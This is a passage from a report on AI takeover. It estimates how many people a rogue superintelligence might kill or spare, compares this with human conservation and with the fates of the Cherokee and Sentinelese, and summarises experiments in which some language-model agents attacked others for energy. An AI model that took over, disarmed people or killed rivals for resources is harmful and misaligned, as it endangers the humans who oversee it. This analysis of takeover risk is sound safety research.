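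The result depends almost entirely on the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little. The reader who doubted that aliens would help puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If it is 15 per cent, and the chance that the motive fails stays at 20 per cent, a small motive would save people in only 12 per cent of takeovers, and industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly nine out of ten.

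One critic of the estimate reaches a similar total in a different way, expecting about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. Across all futures, including those with no takeover, the critic sees a 29 per cent chance that everyone dies or a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent do. The 89 per cent figure follows if takeovers happen only in the first two cases and about half of humanity dies in the second. A remnant in a zoo would count as coexistence in the sense used here, so the two forecasts differ more on how many people die than on whether any survive.

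The critic thinks an outcome where about half of humanity dies is unlikely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Once armies, hospitals and power grids failed, deaths would rise very quickly. The critic compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few impacts have just the right force to kill half the passengers.

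The comparison to a crash suits a single cause that reaches everyone at once, such as a ruined climate. It suits a war less well, because a war may not reach every country. An AI might destroy the countries that could resist it and have no urgent reason to attack the others. Resistance also matters less the stronger the AI is. An AI that could disarm people without killing them would not need to exterminate them in self-defence, though a mild wish to keep them alive would still have to outweigh the trouble of disarming them instead.

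The critic also doubts that a rogue AI would make such calculations at all. Current systems that defy people often seem confused or seem to have slipped into a malicious role, and a superintelligence might likewise kill everyone even against its own interests. This is a fair objection to any forecast based on billionths and trillionths, including Greenblatt's. It makes survival harder to predict but not necessarily less likely, since a confused agent could also spare people for no good reason.

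## What human conduct and simulated agents show

Humans have been the most powerful animals on Earth for thousands of years, and over the last two centuries they have grown far richer. How they treat other species and one another is an indirect test of the earlier argument that an AI would spare people much as humans set aside nature reserves. No one has observed how an agent with the resources of a whole star treats weaker ones.

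### Land, sea and money set aside

In August 2026, Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas* put protected areas at 17.36 per cent of the world's land and inland waters and 9.81 per cent of the sea. Livestock production occupies a larger share of the world's land, over a quarter according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*.

Many reserves are isolated or poorly run. Protected Planet (2024) found that only 8.52 per cent of land was both protected and connected. Governments had promised to protect 10 per cent of the ocean by 2020 but met that target six years late, according to *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026), a press release from the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Only 1.3 per cent of the ocean lay in protected areas where anyone had assessed and reported how well the management worked.

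Humans mostly protect land they don't want for anything else. In 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared protected and unprotected land in 147 countries, and found that most countries had put their reserves on higher, steeper ground, farther from roads and cities. This mildly supports the argument from abundance, since it suggests people spare more when they give up less. The high seas don't fit the pattern. They make up over 60 per cent of the ocean's surface and few people use them, yet reserves cover only 1.66 per cent of them. No single country controls them, and the treaty that lets countries create reserves there came into force only in January 2026.

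The Paulson Institute, an American research group, estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019, or about 0.15 per cent of world output. An agent that gave up the same share of the Sun's output could give a darkened Earth full artificial daylight a million times over. But the institute estimated that governments spent two to four times as much on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harm wildlife as the world spent on protecting biodiversity.

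Conservation can go underfunded even when the missing sum is a tiny share of world economic output. International funding falls $4 billion a year short of what is needed to protect 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030, according to a report cited by HAC for Nature and People, a coalition of governments. For a household that spends $100,000 a year, the same share would be less than $4.

### Fewer wild mammals and more farmed ones

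In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where the study's lead author works, puts wild mammals at 60 million. Wild mammals' share of total mammal weight has fallen from about half to 5 per cent.

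An earlier census, *The global biomass of wild mammals*, put livestock at 630 million tonnes, wild sea mammals at 40 million and wild land mammals at about 20 million. Livestock therefore outweigh wild land mammals by about 30 to one. The estimates are uncertain. A critic's method gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, though Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that about 85 per cent of that weight comes from ten of them. Even if the critic is right, livestock outweigh those 158 species by more than ten to one.

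Wild mammals declined even though the planet came to support nearly three times the total weight of mammals, as people used fossil fuels and fertiliser to feed more people and more cattle. The fertilised grasslands described earlier changed in a similar way, producing more plant matter but fewer species. The decline of wild mammals began before people were wealthy. Our World in Data estimates that wild land mammals had already fallen from 120 million tonnes to 90 million by 10,000 years ago.

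Apart from humans, farmed mammals have gained most from human power. Their numbers have grown because they are useful to people, but most of them live short lives that end in slaughter. A population can also shrink greatly and still survive. The total weight of wild sea mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since the 1850s, but only about 2 per cent of their species have died out.

### Extinctions

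Coexistence here requires only survival, and by that standard humans have a better record. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, count 102 genera (groups of closely related species) that have gone extinct since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of those assessed. They also cite 989 extinct species, roughly 0.6 per cent of the about 163,000 that IUCN has assessed.

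This is still very fast by natural standards. If one species in a million normally died out each year, 163,000 species would have lost about 80 in 500 years. The actual number is 12 times that, or 120 times if the normal rate is one in ten million, as some biologists think. UN News (2019) reported a UN-backed scientific assessment that puts the present rate at tens to hundreds of times the average over the past 10 million years.

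Wiens and Saban find that genera died out fastest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and more slowly since. Those three decades still have the highest extinction rates if 37 "possibly extinct" genera are included, though the rates for some decades since the 1960s are then fairly high too. In Stolte (2025), *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, Wiens attributes part of the slowdown to conservation work. The world economy has grown more than twentyfold since 1900, so the slowdown looks like evidence that wealth helps prevent extinctions.

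Some of the slowdown may have occurred because the most vulnerable island species had already gone, in which case the rate would have fallen even if people had taken no more care than before. Of the extinct genera, 76 per cent lived only on islands, where rats, pigs and goats that people brought did much of the killing. Many of these losses were accidents that brought people no benefit, which shows that a stronger agent can kill weaker ones without considering what it would gain.

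The main threat today is the loss of habitat on the mainland, where people do want the land. Down To Earth's *Desert rain frog, over half of molluscs pushed towards extinction* reports that 28 per cent of the species on IUCN's list are threatened (49,505 of 175,909). Determined work can save some of them. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, was down to about 300 animals in the late 1970s and has recovered enough for IUCN to move it from "endangered" to "near threatened". People had to do more than leave the numbat alone. They spent decades poisoning cats and foxes, building fences and breeding numbats in captivity, and the recovery depends on that work continuing.

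### Whether wealth brings restraint

In the 1990s the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that several kinds of pollution rise as poor countries grow and fall once they are richer. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had proposed a similar curve for inequality. They often test for it by fitting the equation

$$\ln E = a + b\ln y - c\,(\ln y)^2,$$

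where $E$ is damage and $y$ is income per person. If $b$ and $c$ are positive, damage peaks at an income of

$$y^* = e^{\,b/2c}.$$

A small error in $c$ moves the peak a lot. With $b = 4$ and $c = 0.22$, damage starts to fall at an income of about $8,900. With $c = 0.20$, it keeps rising until income reaches about $22,000. So two researchers could agree that the curve exists and still disagree about whether most countries are past the peak.

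Forests seem to fit the curve. They have been spreading across much of Europe for a century or more, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that worldwide deforestation fell from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 10.9 million in the decade to 2025. But replanted forests usually hold fewer species than the old ones did.

Rich countries have also moved some of the damage abroad. Florence Pendrill and colleagues estimated in 2019 that clearing land to grow imported goods offset about a third of the net forest gains in countries whose own forests were growing. In 2025 Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove found that the consumption of 24 rich countries caused, on average, 15 times as much habitat loss for forest animals abroad as in each country itself.

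The evidence is weaker for wildlife in general than for air pollution, and studies have reached mixed results. This difference makes sense because people who pay for cleaner air get to breathe it, while most of the benefit from sparing a distant forest goes to the animals in it. A superintelligence wouldn't need air to breathe, so it would lack the main motive for reducing air pollution, which is the best-supported part of the curve.

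An AI that moved its dirty industry elsewhere could do less harm than rich countries have done, because it could move it into space, where nobody lives. But even if the curve holds, it is little reassurance, because although a polluted river can recover when a country grows rich, species that died out before the peak do not return.

### The Cherokee and the Sentinelese

In the 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and farmland in the south-eastern United States. White settlers in Georgia wanted the land for cotton, and even more after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the ruling. In 1838 some 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began rounding up about 16,000 Cherokee for removal to what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 of the Cherokee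 died.

The United States had plenty of land. It had doubled in size in 1803, and much of the new territory had hardly any settlers. Georgia's land was still worth taking. Similarly, an indifferent agent that already had the rest of the Sun's light would still find the sunlight that reaches Earth worth taking.

The Sentinelese are hunter-gatherers who live on North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean. Their number is unknown, but most estimates are between 50 and a few hundred. They attack most outsiders who land, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. India, which has over 1.4 billion people and claims the island, could easily conquer it. Instead it forbids anyone to go near, and it didn't prosecute any of the islanders for the killing.

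| | Cherokee in the 1830s | Sentinelese today |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the land to the stronger side | High: cotton and gold | Low: 60 square kilometres of forest with no natural harbour |
| Need for their labour | Low, because planters used enslaved workers | None |
| Difficulty of conquest | Low | Very low |
| Law | A court ruled for them and the government ignored it | India bans landings and enforces the ban |

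The Sentinelese have survived even though they are neither useful nor hard to defeat. Their case differs most clearly from other cases in the low value of their land and the Indian government's willingness to obey its own law. These differences are probably connected, since India gives up almost nothing by obeying.

Events on neighbouring islands suggest how much the land matters. The Great Andamanese numbered several thousand when Britain built a prison colony around one of their harbours in 1858. Disease killed most of them, and about 50 remain. Farther south, India has approved a large port on Great Nicobar, home to a few hundred Shompen hunter-gatherers, although the law meant to protect the Sentinelese also covers them.

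India passed its law protecting the Sentinelese in 1956, when it was a very poor country, so its restraint didn't depend on wealth. India's treatment of them is the best human example of a strong party sparing a weak one because it saw some value in their survival and little in what they had. An agent with a galaxy might also see little value in the Earth's resources, but to spare humans it would need to put at least a little value on their survival, as India does with the Sentinelese.

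The Cherokee survived too, and the Cherokee Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens. In this report's terms, they suffered expropriation and still coexist with the people who took their land. The United States had promised that their new territory would never become part of a state without their consent. When settlers wanted that land too, Congress broke up the tribal holdings, and the territory became part of Oklahoma in 1907. This was the kind of commitment problem Fearon describes, since the Cherokee could not make the stronger side keep its promise.

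### AI agents with plenty and with too little

Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave when resources run short. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Each agent loses 1 unit of energy when it stays put and 2 when it moves, gains 50 from each food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions describe these rules but don't tell the agent to survive.

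In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it immediately killed the other.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
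| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column gives the results without the game instruction. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials. If so, the drop in GPT-4o's attacks from five in six to one in six could easily be luck, since a difference that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect. A model that never attacked in six trials might still attack more than a third of the time over more trials.

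The agents shared more when food was plentiful, but attacks still occurred. In runs of 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked. These runs differed from the two-agent test in many other ways, such as the number of agents and the distance between them, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in behavior came from scarcity.

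Two other results suggest that abundance doesn't always stop agents from seeking more. With plenty of food and no way to attack, GPT-4o mini agents reproduced without being told to, until their numbers were growing exponentially. In a world with two rich patches of food and a population cap, GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had enough, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied scarcity more systematically. Seven agents, each running a small language model, repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource with room for one to six of them. If too many tried, the resource overloaded and those who had held back scored a point. Otherwise, those who had used it scored a point. The agents saw how many had tried in recent rounds but didn't know the capacity. Johnson ran most versions 20 times, for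 500 rounds each time.

When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that flipped weighted coins. With room for only one, learning groups that also formed factions overloaded it 91.5 per cent of the time, while coin-flippers that each try with a probability of one in seven would do so only 26 per cent of the time. With room for six, the learning groups almost never overloaded it, while coin-flippers that each try with a probability of six in seven would do so 34 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the coin-flippers, because Johnson set their odds so that the average number trying matched the capacity.

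The result depends on capacity per agent, so doubling the resource doesn't help if the number of agents doubles too. This agrees with the population models, in which abundance lasts only until the population grows to match the resource. Some agents also benefited greatly from scarcity. When there was room for only one agent, the faction members who followed their model's predictions won 84 per cent of the time, mostly by holding back while the others overloaded the system.

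These experiments provide very little evidence about how a superintelligence would treat humanity. Johnson's agents can lower one another's scores by crowding the resource but have no way to attack, and Masumori and Ikegami's agents start as equals, so neither study tests how a strong agent chooses to treat a weak one. Small models that predict the next number in a list don't plan centuries ahead, and a chatbot in a grid world may be imitating stories about survival. At most, the studies show that capable models don't reliably share under pressure, and that scarcity can make a group of equals worse at coordinating.

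### How humans differ from a superintelligence

Human conduct is better evidence than these simulations, but humans have reasons for restraint that an AI might lack. They conserve some of nature out of self-interest, because they need insects to pollinate crops and forests to hold soil and water. An agent that runs on sunlight and minerals would need neither. Humans also can't yet replace everything they use, and when they replaced working horses with engines, the number of horses fell sharply.

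Humans also share feelings with other animals. They evolved to care for their young and respond to signs of pain, and they sympathise more easily with a whale than with a snail. Some of these feelings may carry over to AIs trained on human writing, as Heylighen expects, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's willingness to share is consistent with that. An AI whose motives came from another source might not have them.

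The human record is too harsh a test in another way, because humans have never been rich enough for sparing wildlife to be trivial. Protecting 30 per cent of the land means giving up farms and mines that people want, whereas an AI that could use all of the Sun's output would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving the Earth its sunlight. If an AI cared about people a thousandth as much as humans seem to care about wildlife, and gave them a matching share of its resources, people would have far more energy than they needed. The record gives no similar reason for optimism about an indifferent agent, because the species that humans never thought about survived mainly where nobody wanted their habitat.

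Humans have no dealings with most species, including most of those in the soil and the deep sea. For a long time, this kept snails and mussels around deep-sea vents safe. Now that machines can reach the minerals there, mining threatens 125 of the 201 mollusc species found only at such vents, according to Down To Earth. More than 30 vent species are doing well because they live inside marine reserves. A Dyson swarm would affect every habitat on Earth at once by blocking sunlight, so people couldn't rely on being overlooked.
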